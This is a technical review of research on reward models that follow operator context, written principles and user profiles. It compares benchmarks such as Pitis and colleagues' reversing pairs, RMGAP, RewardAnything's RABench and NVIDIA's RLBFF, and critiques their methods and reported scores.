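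The labels are therefore reliable, but the items are easy, as Pitis and colleagues acknowledge. In the pizza example, a model could choose correctly just by matching topics, since the criterion and answer A both mention nutrition and history. The researchers also told GPT-4 Turbo to avoid direct opposites and criteria about simplicity or level of detail, so the dataset provides little evidence of how reward models would handle an operator's request for shorter answers.

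### Misjudging the answers or the context

Pitis and colleagues also derived a bound that splits a reward model's error into two parts. Suppose a request could come from several contexts z, each with probability p(z), and Δ_z is the amount by which A is truly better than B in context z. The true gap for the request is the average over contexts:

Δ = Σ p(z) Δ_z

The derivation assumes that the reward model's gap is a similar average, with its own estimates marked by hats:

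Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z) Δ̂_z

An ordinary reward model never calculates p̂(z), so this assumption is a way of analysing its scores, not a description of how it works. Subtracting the second equation from the first, then adding and subtracting Σ p(z) Δ̂_z, gives:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z) (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ Δ̂_z (p(z) − p̂(z))

The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, so:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

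The first term is the error from misjudging the answers in each context. The second is the error from misjudging which contexts are likely, and it counts most where the model strongly prefers one answer.

Suppose 70 percent of people who ask for the pizza essay are in the nutrition class, where the true gap is 2, and the rest are in the business competition, where it is −2. The true overall gap is 0.8 in favour of A. A reward model that estimates the nutrition class's share at 40 percent and the gaps at 1.5 and −1.5 gets an overall gap of −0.3, so it scores B higher. Its error is 1.1. The first term of the bound is 0.5 and the second is 0.9, for a total of 1.4.

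If the true context is c and the model assumes ĉ, the bound becomes:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

If an operator states the context, the model doesn't have to guess it, so the second term should disappear. But if a model ignores context, its gap is the same in every context, so the second term is already zero and all of its error is in the first. Stating the context therefore helps only if the model can judge answers well given that context.

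How specific the context is also matters. An empty context needs no guessing but leaves the request ambiguous. A context that names the better answer makes judging trivial, but someone first has to know which answer is better. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes.

### The same model before and after training

The main experiment used an existing 7-billion-parameter scalar reward model based on Mistral. The researchers first tested it with prompting alone. They put the context before the conversation and asked for the reply that a reasonable evaluator would score highest given that context.

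They then fine-tuned the model for one pass over about 34,000 examples: 10,167 with criteria, 10,167 with scenarios, and 13,333 from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The UltraFeedback examples had filler contexts such as "Overall quality" or "N/A", presumably so that the model would still work without a specific instruction.

| Model, with context in its input | Stated criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
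|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B), prompted only | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| UltraRM (13B), prompted only | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B), prompted only | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted only | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Even before fine-tuning, the Mistral model was clearly using the criteria, since its accuracy was 86.7 percent with them and 51 percent without them. It was less accurate on scenarios, at 74.9 percent, because it had to infer the criterion. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 98.5 percent on criteria and 96.2 percent on scenarios.

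Those two test sets came from the same process as the training data. Multifaceted Bench is a better test of whether the skill transfers, because another team wrote it and the fine-tuned model had not trained on it. It pairs answers to the same request that were written for different system prompts (standing instructions to a chatbot). The gain there was 10.8 points, and the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter one by 10 points.

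GPT-4 Turbo could probably have done better, because it scored each answer separately with a whole number from 1 to 10, without reasoning first, and the researchers broke ties at random. But after training, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model overtook the much larger models. It went from 76.1 to 96.8 percent on criteria and from 65.5 to 90.9 percent on scenarios. On Multifaceted Bench it rose only from 59.7 to 68.1 percent.

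The kind of training data mattered more than the amount. Pitis and colleagues also fine-tuned the Mistral model on 40,000 examples from Preference Bench's accompanying training set, in which the criterion rarely changes the winner. Accuracy rose only to 79.8 percent on scenarios and fell to 64.1 percent on Multifaceted Bench, below the original model. When they added training data from the makers of Multifaceted Bench to the mix, accuracy on that benchmark reached 86.3 percent. Training on only the reversing pairs and UltraFeedback had achieved a little over half of the possible gain.

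The model was fine-tuned once to use context, and the same weights then handled every criterion in the test set. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a reward model retrained for a single objective would do better still. That would be hard to test with this dataset, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the criteria for one request each.

With real human preferences, finding the right context was the harder part. The researchers took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and had GPT-4 guess a context from the request and the answers. The fine-tuned model's accuracy rose only from 77.2 to 78.1 percent, and the original did slightly better, at 79.3 percent. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, the fine-tuned model reached 90.9 percent and the original 85.9 percent. Those figures are inflated, because a context written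 with knowledge of the choice can reveal it. Still, the fine-tuned model beat the original only when the context was informative.

### Instructions that the models ignored

Two unusual instructions showed how strongly a model's ordinary preferences can persist. The "nonsense" instruction described a game in which answers should make no sense and ratings should be random, so the accuracy of a model that follows it should fall to 50 percent. The "bad examples" instruction was to rate poor answers higher, so accuracy should fall far below 50 percent. The table gives results on Preference Bench.

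| Model | No instruction | Nonsense | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 89.4% | 80.8% | 50.5% |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 91.3% | 54.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 88.3% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 91.6% | 28.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4% | 49.3% | 30.9% |

Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion parameters) rated the good answer higher almost as often when the instruction asked for the opposite, even though it had scored 85 percent on the stated criteria. A reward model can apparently follow a reasonable preference and still ignore an instruction that conflicts with general quality.

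The nonsense test is hard to interpret because a scalar reward model can't give random ratings. The larger Llama model's 28.9 percent may mean it followed the first half of the instruction and favoured whichever answer made less sense. The bad-examples test is clearer. A complete reversal would have taken the fine-tuned Mistral model from 91.3 to 8.7 percent, and its score fell by about three-quarters of that amount. On Chatbot Arena it scored 51.8 percent under the same instruction, which means it dropped its usual preferences without reversing them.

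The fine-tuning data may explain this. A reasonable person might hold any of its criteria, and both answers were supposed to be good. Adding negated principles, as in SALMON's training data, might have helped.

### User profiles inferred from a few choices

An operator may not know how to describe what a user wants, so Pitis and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the description from examples. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the 1,000 test pairs from the point of view of five invented users, each with a written profile. It then wrote a new profile of a user from between 2 and 32 of that user's choices on other pairs. The fine-tuned Mistral model received this new profile as context, with no change to its weights.

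| Context given to the reward model | User 3 | User 5 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 55.5% | 57.1% | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 66.9% | 60.1% | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.4% | 60.5% | 76.2% |
| True profile | 81.5% | 67.2% | 80.3% |

On average, 32 choices gave 85 percent of the benefit of the true profile. For user 3, whose tastes conflicted with the reward model's defaults, two choices raised accuracy from well below chance to slightly above it. User 5 gained much less.

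These accuracies were lower than with criteria or scenarios, which fits the idea that a broad context settles fewer comparisons, but noisy labels probably account for part of the drop. GPT-4 Turbo had produced the labels by reasoning about both answers together, and when it scored the answers separately under the true profiles, it matched those labels only 73.8 percent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the original profiles, made the choices and inferred the new profiles, so real people's choices might be harder to summarise.

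Unlike reward factorization, this method stores the user's preferences as text, so an operator can read the profile and correct it.

### RMGAP: preferences in the user's request

Newer reward models still have trouble when the preference is only implied. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models, counting a language model separately for each way of using it as a judge. Their benchmark has 1,097 instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety, built as follows:

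1. A program assigns four style profiles to a request from an existing dataset. Each profile sets five levels: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.
2. Language models write an answer for each profile.
3. A language model reads all four answers and writes a new request for each one, describing a situation in which that answer fits best.
4. Language models paraphrase every new request twice, so each instance has four answers and twelve requests.

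In one instance, all four answers explain armed robbery. One is a short, formal definition matched to a request from someone preparing legal documents, and another is a long, chatty explanation matched to a request from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers.

As in the pizza data, a model can't succeed by always favouring the same answer. Each of the four answers is the right choice for a quarter of the requests, so a fixed ranking gives 50 percent pairwise accuracy and 25 percent accuracy at picking the best of four. The consistency score is the share of cases where all three wordings of a request produce the same ranking. Random rankings would match about 0.2 percent of the time.

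| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, scalar) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging good or not | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each answer from 1 to 10 | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |

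The best results are well above chance, so the leading models do use the request, but they pick the wrong answer about half the time. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters did as well as a prompted model with 235 billion. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the instances by hand but report no human accuracy, so we don't know how close to 100 percent a perfect judge would get. In the armed robbery example, two of the requests are for simple explanations in everyday language, and people might reasonably disagree about which casual answer suits each request.

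Scoring from 1 to 10 did badly partly because the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.77 percent pairwise with this method, below the 50 percent it would get from a fixed ranking without ties.

Consistency is a strict measure because a model fails even if it swaps only the third and fourth answers. It does not measure accuracy, since a model that ignored the request would be perfectly consistent. Two chatbots whose word probabilities served as reward scores had consistency of 56 and 59 percent but pairwise accuracy of only about 55 percent.

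Models that ranked all four answers at once had low consistency, which Zhou and Li attribute to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible rankings. But they also shuffled the answers before each ranking, so some of the variation may come from the order in which the answers were presented instead of the wording of the request.

The Mistral reward model that Pitis and colleagues started from scored 50.01 percent pairwise on RMGAP, with consistency of 0.60 percent, which looks like a technical fault. A working model that ignored the request would have repeated its rankings, but this model's rankings were close to random. It had also used stated criteria well in 2024.

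Rewording a request can greatly improve a reward model's accuracy when the original request is unusual. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports a test in which five reward models scored everyday moral judgements as answers to a fixed yes-or-no question. Their accuracy ranged from 39.4 to 89.3 percent. With an instruction that matched the task, all five scored at least 95.9 percent. A low score can therefore come from a poorly worded request as well as from a lack of ability.

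RMGAP puts its preferences in the user's request, so it does not test operator prompts. The instructions to the generative judges mentioned only general qualities such as relevance, accuracy and helpfulness. A reward model has to infer the desired style as well as recognise it, so both terms of the error bound apply. An operator who asked for "a terse, formal definition" might get much better results. RABench, the test set for Yu and colleagues' reward model, does supply a written principle. Neither Pitis and colleagues nor Zhou and Li trained a policy against the reward models they tested, so it is uncertain how much these differences would affect a chatbot.

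### The part of a reward that ignores the prompt

Training on ordinary preference data does little to make a reward model use the request. Each pair of answers usually appears with only one request, so the model can lower its loss by learning which answers are generally preferred. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, found signs of this in a public reward model based on Llama 3. When they replaced the request with a random one from the same dataset, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed centred on its original value.

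They split a reward into a part that depends on both the prompt and the answer, and a "prompt-free" part that depends only on the answer:

r(x, y) = r_related(x, y) + r_free(y)

Here the prompt x is whatever comes before the answer, usually the user's request. Suppose a reward model scores pizza answer A higher than answer B by 2.1 for the nutrition class and by 1.9 for the business competition, and the two prompts are equally likely. The prompt-free gap is the average, 2.0, and the prompt-related gaps are 0.1 and −0.1. The model picks A both times. A model with gaps of 2 and −2 has a prompt-free gap of zero and correctly picks A for the class and B for the competition.

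A plain average over prompts would not always work, because one extreme score can dominate it. If A leads by 10 under one prompt and trails by 1 under nine others, the average gap is 0.1 in A's favour, although the model usually prefers B. The researchers therefore define the prompt-free gap d as the number that satisfies:

average over prompts of σ(Δ(x) − d) = 1/2

In this example d is about −0.78, which correctly favours B. The left side falls steadily as d rises, so binary search can find d without training another model. Prompts that are more likely to have produced the two answers get more weight in the average.

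The formula comes from an information-theory requirement that preferences based on the prompt-related part give no information about the model's prompt-free preferences. Among the splits that meet this requirement, the researchers choose the one with the most varied prompt-related preferences.

Other experiments show that the prompt-free part is only a partial explanation. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that score solutions to maths problems. Using one of them to choose the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy from 64.4 to 66.5 percent. When the question was deleted from the reward model's input, accuracy was still 66.1 percent. But changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than deleting it did, so the scores evidently depended on whether the question and solution matched. A full solution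 often repeats enough of the problem for a reward model to assess it without the question, so the small effect of deleting the question doesn't prove that a model ignores questions.

Reward models can also use the prompt in a way that score gaps don't reveal. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that the average score for each request correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58 across requests in the original HelpSteer data. When the researchers replaced every request with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The scores therefore contained information about how good the answers to a request were as a group. That information cancels out when a model compares two answers to the same request, so it can't help the model follow an instruction about which one to prefer.

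Mao, Xu and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the order of training:

1. For each pair in a batch, calculate the prompt-free gap between the chosen and rejected answers.
2. Divide the batch into low and high gaps, using a threshold that moves as training proceeds.
3. Train on the pairs with low gaps.
4. Put the others back into the pool, where they can return a limited number of times.

A high prompt-free gap means the model already favours the chosen answer regardless of the prompt, so more training on that pair could strengthen this shortcut. A negative gap means the model's general preference is wrong for that pair, so training on the pair corrects the preference or teaches the model to use the prompt.

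They tested this on data in which the chosen answer was longer 80 percent of the time. A 1-billion-parameter reward model trained normally on these data quickly learned to prefer length and scored 50.6 percent on RewardBench. Trained with the new method, it scored 55.8 percent.

A second test used examples similar to the reversing pairs. For half of the original examples, the researchers added a copy with the two answers swapped and a sentence asking for the longest or shortest possible answer, whichever matched the newly preferred answer. With ordinary training, adding these copies lowered the RewardBench score from 52.0 to 46.4 percent. The new method recovered most of the loss, reaching 51.6 percent. Reversed examples had instead helped Pitis and colleagues' model, perhaps because it was larger, had already been trained as a reward model, and saw thousands of different contexts rather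 than two stock sentences about length.

The remedy also worked on an unmodified preference dataset, raising RewardBench accuracy from 63 to 72 percent for a reward model based on Llama 3 and from 55 to 64 percent for one based on Mistral. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a decoder to recover the prompt's intent from the answer, and use the decoder's error as an extra signal when training the reward model. With Gemma 2 models, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22 to 86.83 percent.

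These gains show that discouraging shortcuts that ignore the prompt can improve general accuracy. They are weaker evidence about whether reward models use operator prompts, because RewardBench never adds an instruction that reverses which answer to a request is correct. Pitis and colleagues' pairs would test either remedy more directly.

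## A reward model trained to follow any written principle (RewardAnything, 2025)

SALMON's reward model and synthetic training data were not released, and the model was given few tests on unfamiliar principles. In 2025 Yu and colleagues, at Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI, trained RewardAnything, a generative reward model with 8 billion parameters, to judge answers by principles it had never seen. They also built a benchmark, RABench, to measure how well it did so.

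### Principles, labels and training

Yu and colleagues' 200 handwritten principles cover content, logic, structure, style and tone. Some are as simple as a preference for clear language without jargon. Others are elaborate, such as one that asks the chatbot to tease users gently about their questions while building their confidence. The team labelled answers for the 150 training principles and the 50 in RABench in much the same way:

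1. Ten language models answer a request, with instructions to follow one of the principles.
2. Four language models act as judges: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Every judge scores the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they follow the principle, and ranks them.
3. In each judge's ranking, an algorithm finds the longest chain of answers whose order enough judges support with their scores, for example three of the four.
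4. The longest chain from any judge becomes the consensus ranking. The algorithm adds the remaining answers at the end and takes all the scores from that one judge.

The last step can produce labels that rank an answer below one that every judge considered worse. For example, all four judges might put answer A first and answer D last, but split evenly over whether B or C comes second. The longest supported chain is then A, B, D or A, C, D, and the published pseudocode puts the missing answer below D.

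Human reviewers could have caught such errors in RABench. Two annotators checked every consensus ranking, and the team kept only the 1,002 that both accepted, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The annotators agreed 89 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Accepting a ranking is easier than making one, so they may have accepted orders they wouldn't have chosen themselves. No human checked the roughly 4,000 training examples.

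The team then trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning. In this stage the reward model is itself the policy, and it learns to write better evaluations of a list of answers. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has it write 20 evaluations of the same list and compares each with the consensus labels. Evaluations that earn more than the group's average become more likely. The reward is:

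reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy

The format part checks that the output is readable and complete, includes reasoning, and has scores that agree with the ranking. The accuracy part penalises swapping two answers according to how far apart their labelled scores are. If the labels give A, B and C scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping A and B is penalised more than swapping B and C. The model also gets partial credit for scores close to the labels. An evaluation with a perfect format score and an accuracy of 0.5 gets 0.575, while one with a format score of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.8 gets 0.755.

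The training did not make the outputs fully consistent. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation, and the principle is the one about gentle teasing. RewardAnything gave 1 out of 5 to a serious refusal and 2 out of 5 to a playful answer that listed tools for the job, but it ranked the refusal higher.

The contradiction matters because Yu and colleagues' sample code for training a policy uses only the score, which is higher for the answer with the tools than for the refusal. The code also gives the reward model one answer at a time, so the model can't compare answers and probably produces many ties. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA note that GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward.

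### Results on RABench

The table gives each model's pairwise accuracy and Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, the accuracy should equal (1 + τ) / 2, which is shown in the last column.

| Model | Reported accuracy | Kendall's τ | Accuracy implied by τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything (8B) | 81.9% | 0.653 | 82.6% |
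| Qwen3-8B, its untrained base | 71.3% | 0.530 | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 0.649 | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% | 0.615 | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 0.601 | 80.1% |
| FsfairX (scalar) | 71.4% | 0.429 | 71.5% |
| GRM (scalar) | 64.8% | 0.295 | 64.8% |
| Skywork (scalar) | 63.0% | 0.261 | 63.0% |

RewardAnything beat its base model by 10.6 points and came within a point of GPT-4.1, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. The conventional scalar reward models, which were not trained to follow principles, scored from 63.0 to 71.4 percent.

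For most models the last column matches the reported accuracy almost exactly, but for Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro the reported accuracy is 5 and 7 points lower. The most likely explanation is that these two models sometimes returned incomplete or unreadable rankings, which counted as wrong for accuracy but were left out of τ. Gemini's score of 36.6 percent on maths pairs in another benchmark, which is worse than guessing, supports this explanation. If it is right, RewardAnything beat its base model by about 6 points on readable rankings, and the rest of its gain came from learning to produce a ranking reliably, which is useful but isn't the same as understanding principles better.

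GPT-4.1's score is hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges that produced the labels. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini have the same advantage, and RewardAnything has a weaker version of it because the same judges labelled its training data. RewardAnything's score of 81.9 percent therefore measures how well it reproduces the judges' shared preferences on new principles. That may be close to the highest score the labels allow, since GPT-4.1 itself agreed with the consensus on only 82.5 percent of pairs. RewardAnything scored 73.5 percent on a later NVIDIA test labelled by people.

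Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | RABench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| No reward for format | 78.5% |
| Accuracy reward only for exact matches | 78.2% |
| No reasoning before the verdict | 73.9% |
| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |

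The version without principles ranked 67.4 percent of pairs correctly, so its margin over chance was more than half of the full model's. The other 14 points or so of the full model's accuracy depended on having principles to read. The ten models that wrote the answers presumably differed in ability, and a weak model's answer tends to be worse under almost any principle. RABench also has no equivalent of Pitis and colleagues' reversing pairs, because the models wrote the answers to each request for a single principle.

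Supervised fine-tuning on the same data left the model 9 points worse than it was before any training. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone tends to memorise the data, while reinforcement learning generalises better. They compare the fine-tuned version to SALMON, but the resemblance is loose because SALMON's reward model was scalar.

### Which wordings worked

A separate experiment gives better evidence that one fixed reward model can change its ranking to suit an instruction. It used RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one from the same language model. In the easy pairs the correct answer is the longer and more elaborate of the two. In the normal pairs both have the same style, and in the hard pairs the wrong answer is the elaborate one. Yu and colleagues kept RewardAnything's weights fixed and tried eight principles:

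| Principle, paraphrased | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length matters | 82.6% | 50.4% | 20.5% |
| Length first, correctness breaks ties | 85.7% | 54.2% | 25.8% |
| Length and correctness count equally | 89.2% | 75.0% | 60.7% |
| Correctness first, length breaks ties | 89.1% | 85.2% | 81.6% |
| Only correctness matters | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.5% |
| Prefer good responses | 90.9% | 82.3% | 75.0% |
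| Be accurate and detailed | 87.1% | 74.5% | 65.8% |
| Correctness first, then detail, then format | 91.8% | 84.4% | 77.9% |

A model that judged only by length would score near 100 percent on the easy pairs, about 50 on the normal ones and near 0 on the hard ones. Told to consider only length, RewardAnything scored 82.6, 50.4 and 20.5 percent. Told to consider only correctness, it scored above 82 percent on all three. Changing one sentence of the prompt therefore reversed most of its choices on the hard pairs. It largely followed the length instruction even though most people would call that instruction a bad one. Length is easy to detect, however, so the result may not extend to subtler qualities.

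Yu and colleagues draw two lessons about writing principles. The first is to say which goal takes priority. Accuracy on the hard pairs was more than 20 points lower when the principle treated length and correctness as equally important than when it put correctness first.

RewardAnything's second lesson is that listing objectives without rules for applying them can be worse than a vague principle. On the hard pairs, the model scored 9 points lower with "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" than with "Good responses are preferred". A simpler explanation is that the wrong answer in the hard pairs is the more detailed one, so a model that rewards detail as instructed will pick it more often. The researchers could have tested their explanation with a list of objectives that the benchmark doesn't penalise.

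The longest principle, which explains how to rank correctness, detail and formatting, averaged 84.7 percent across the three levels. "Only correctness matters" also averaged 84.7, and correctness first with length as a tiebreaker averaged 85.3. Elaborate rules therefore scored no higher in this test than a single sentence with a clear priority. Yu and colleagues do not report how much the scores change when someone rephrases a principle without changing its meaning, which an operator would also need to know.

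### The corrected RM-Bench score

In their main RM-Bench comparison, Yu and colleagues gave every model a principle that put factual accuracy ahead of presentation. They reported an overall score of 86.4 percent for RewardAnything, the highest in their table. The benchmark's maintainers then noticed that that figure didn't match the model's scores in the four domains, which were 76.7 for chat, 90.3 for maths, 75.2 for code and 90.2 for safety. RM-Bench defines the overall score as the unweighted average of the four, which is 83.1.

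Wang and colleagues found that the score of 86.4 came from weighting each RM-Bench domain by its number of samples: 129 in chat, 529 in maths, 228 in code and 441 in safety. This raised the score because RewardAnything did best in the two largest domains. Its corrected score is below that of a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, another reasoning reward model, which scored 83.9. RewardAnything still leads on the hard pairs, with a corrected 81.5 percent against 76.7.

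The correction barely changes the gain from training. Yu and colleagues reported 75.0 for the base model, Qwen3-8B, and its domain scores show that this average was weighted the same way. Its plain average is 71.3, so RewardAnything's lead over it is 11.8 points instead of 11.4. The error mainly affected the comparison with RM-R1, because RM-R1's score came from another paper and was already a plain average.

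### One new principle for a safer chatbot

To test whether RewardAnything could train a policy, Yu and colleagues wrote one principle that was not among the 200. It put safety first but discouraged needless refusals of harmless or borderline requests. After safety, it gave equal weight to warmth, helpfulness, and humour that could deflect mild harm. They then trained another copy of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 requests from a public safety dataset, using RewardAnything as the only source of reward.

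For comparison, the team trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B on the same requests with the Skywork reward model, which they chose for its strong safety score on RM-Bench. They tested both policies on XSTest, which has 250 safe requests (many of which sound dangerous) and 200 unsafe ones.

The policy trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer of the safe requests than either the original Qwen3-8B or the Skywork policy, though the difference may amount to only a few requests, since each is 0.4 percent of the safe set. It still refused unsafe requests at a high rate, but more of its refusals were sympathetic and offered an alternative. When asked how to slash an ex-partner's tyres, it acknowledged the user's anger, described the harm to others who rely on the car, and suggested professional help. The Skywork policy replied briefly that it couldn't advise on illegal acts. On MT-Bench, GPT-4.1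 preferred the RewardAnything policy's answers to those of the other two by a significant margin.

These results show that a sentence or two can produce a usable reward for a mixed objective, but not that a prompted reward model is as good as a retrained one, because nobody retrained Skywork for this objective. Skywork had learned general preferences, which may give little weight to warmth and gentle humour, so training a policy on its scores may have done little to make the policy warmer.

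Other differences favoured RewardAnything too. It and the policy were both built on Qwen3-8B, while Skywork was built on Llama 3.1. Malik and colleagues had found that policies do much worse when the reward model comes from a different base model. GPT-4.1, the judge on MT-Bench, had also helped to label RewardAnything's training data.

The team could have tested this directly with fairly little extra work. The four judges could have labelled several thousand answers under the safety principle alone, and the team could have trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on those labels as a third reward model. Qwen3-8B with no further training and the principle in its prompt would have been a useful fourth, since it would show whether the one-off training in following principles was necessary.

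### R3 and later systems

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on the idea that supervised fine-tuning can't teach a model to follow principles. They fine-tuned reward models to judge answers by a written rubric supplied as input. This raised Qwen3-8B, the base model RewardAnything also uses, from 72.4 to 81.4 percent on RM-Bench, only 1.7 points below RewardAnything's corrected score.

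The difference probably comes from the training data. Anugraha and colleagues drew a varied sample of 20,000 examples from 45 public sources and had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, write its reasoning and a score for each. They discarded the examples where its score disagreed with the existing label, which left about 14,000. For a smaller set of 4,000, they also removed any example that a 4-billion-parameter model got right in all five attempts. The reward models therefore learned to imitate reasoning that had reached the right answer.

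Their ablations support this explanation. The full 14-billion-parameter version scored 83.5 percent on RM-Bench, compared with 76.3 percent without rubrics and 71.2 percent without reasoning. Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned version learned from labels that contained only scores and rankings, so it may have failed because it had no reasoning to imitate.

R3 handles more kinds of judgment than RewardAnything. It can score a single answer from 1 to 5, choose between two answers, or give a true-or-false verdict. But there is less evidence that it changes its verdict when the rubric changes. Most of its benchmarks have one correct answer per example under any sensible rubric, as RM-Bench does when the criterion is correctness. Anugraha and colleagues point out that every test example came with its own rubric, so all the rubrics were new to the model. They therefore couldn't compare its accuracy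 on familiar and unfamiliar rubrics.

Several reward models were each used to train a policy, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot that scored 15.70 on WildBench, a set of real user requests. Training with the 14-billion-parameter R3 raised the score to 23.45, while training with two 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward models raised it to 22.83 and 23.30. On MT-Bench, the policy trained with the better NVIDIA model scored 6.38, and the one trained with R3 scored 6.20. All the runs optimized for general quality, so they test R3 as a general-purpose reward model and provide little evidence about switching to a new objective.

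*mR3* (Anugraha, 2026) extends the approach with a multilingual successor to R3. In studies with 20 annotators across 12 languages, people preferred the mR3 models' reasoning, including in languages that have very little written material and were absent from the training data. RewardAnything's evaluation had no such human check on the explanations.

Other teams have relied on written criteria without training a special reward model. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes judges that read an evaluation "skill" before choosing the best of four answers. The researchers developed the skills on 500 benchmark cases and kept another 1,263 for testing, which guards against wording that works only on the cases used to develop it.

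*AdaPRA* goes further by letting the judge rewrite its own criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews a data-science agent's work against 19 starting rubrics, runs code to check the agent's claims, and adds or retires rubrics as it learns what goes wrong on each task. It sends the agent written feedback during the task instead of a reward for training. Adding this reviewer raised the agent's average leaderboard position on 38 prediction contests from about the 61st percentile to the 69th, with the rest of the setup unchanged. The system also beat one that used DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter reward model built to check data-science steps. However, Claude is far more capable than DataPRM's base model, so the win can't be credited to written rubrics alone.

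## A reward model trained on 1,414 principles from human feedback (NVIDIA, 2025)

Yu and colleagues wrote RewardAnything's 200 principles themselves and used language models to label the answers. In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang and colleagues took both the principles and the labels from people's written comments on chatbot answers, which gave them 1,414 different principles. Each label is a yes or a no, and the principle can change from one example to the next. The team also trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on people's preferences between the same answers, so the work comes closer than most to a fair comparison between a reward model that is given principles and one that isn't.

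### Turning comments into labels

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, describe how NVIDIA collected the comments. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries read chatbot answers and wrote two to ten sentences on how helpful each one was. They could look facts up online but couldn't use language models, and those who judged science or code needed a relevant degree or work experience. NVIDIA originally wanted the comments for training one model to criticise answers and another to revise them. For RLBFF, the team reused 40,821 requests, with two answers to each and up to three comments on every answer. It converted the comments in five steps:

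1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads a comment and lists the principles that the annotator applied. For each one it quotes the supporting words and marks the answer "yes", "no" or "partially". A complaint that some code lacks inline comments, for example, becomes a "no" for including them.
2. A text-matching program discards any principle whose quotation doesn't resemble something in the comment (2.2 percent of them).
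3. The researchers drop "helpfulness", because it means overall quality and every comment had to begin with a verdict on it.
4. They drop the "partially" verdicts (13.8 percent), since nobody can tell whether "partially" means 10 percent or 90.
5. Another model measures how similar the principles are in meaning. A principle survives only if every other annotator who commented on the answer raised a similar one.

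The last step removed far more than the others. Of the roughly 1.2 million principles DeepSeek-V3 had listed, about 100,000 remained, or 33,000 if the three annotators' versions of a principle count as one. A looser and a tighter definition of "similar" gave 95,000 and 11,000 examples respectively, and both made the reward model less accurate. When three volunteers checked 126 examples, their majority verdict agreed with the extracted label 88.9 percent of the time. In the published description, step 5 compares only the principles, so it is unclear what happened when annotators raised the same principle but disagreed about whether the answer met it.

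Requiring three people to raise the same point favours obvious qualities. Clarity, accuracy and relevance are the most common. More than half of the principles are a single word and none is longer than nine, so none could set out priorities between several goals as RewardAnything's longer principles do. There are about 23 examples per principle on average, and many principles must have far fewer. In effect, the training produces a very large collection of single-attribute reward models that share one network. It includes less training in following a paragraph of instructions such as an operator might write.

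### A score from one token

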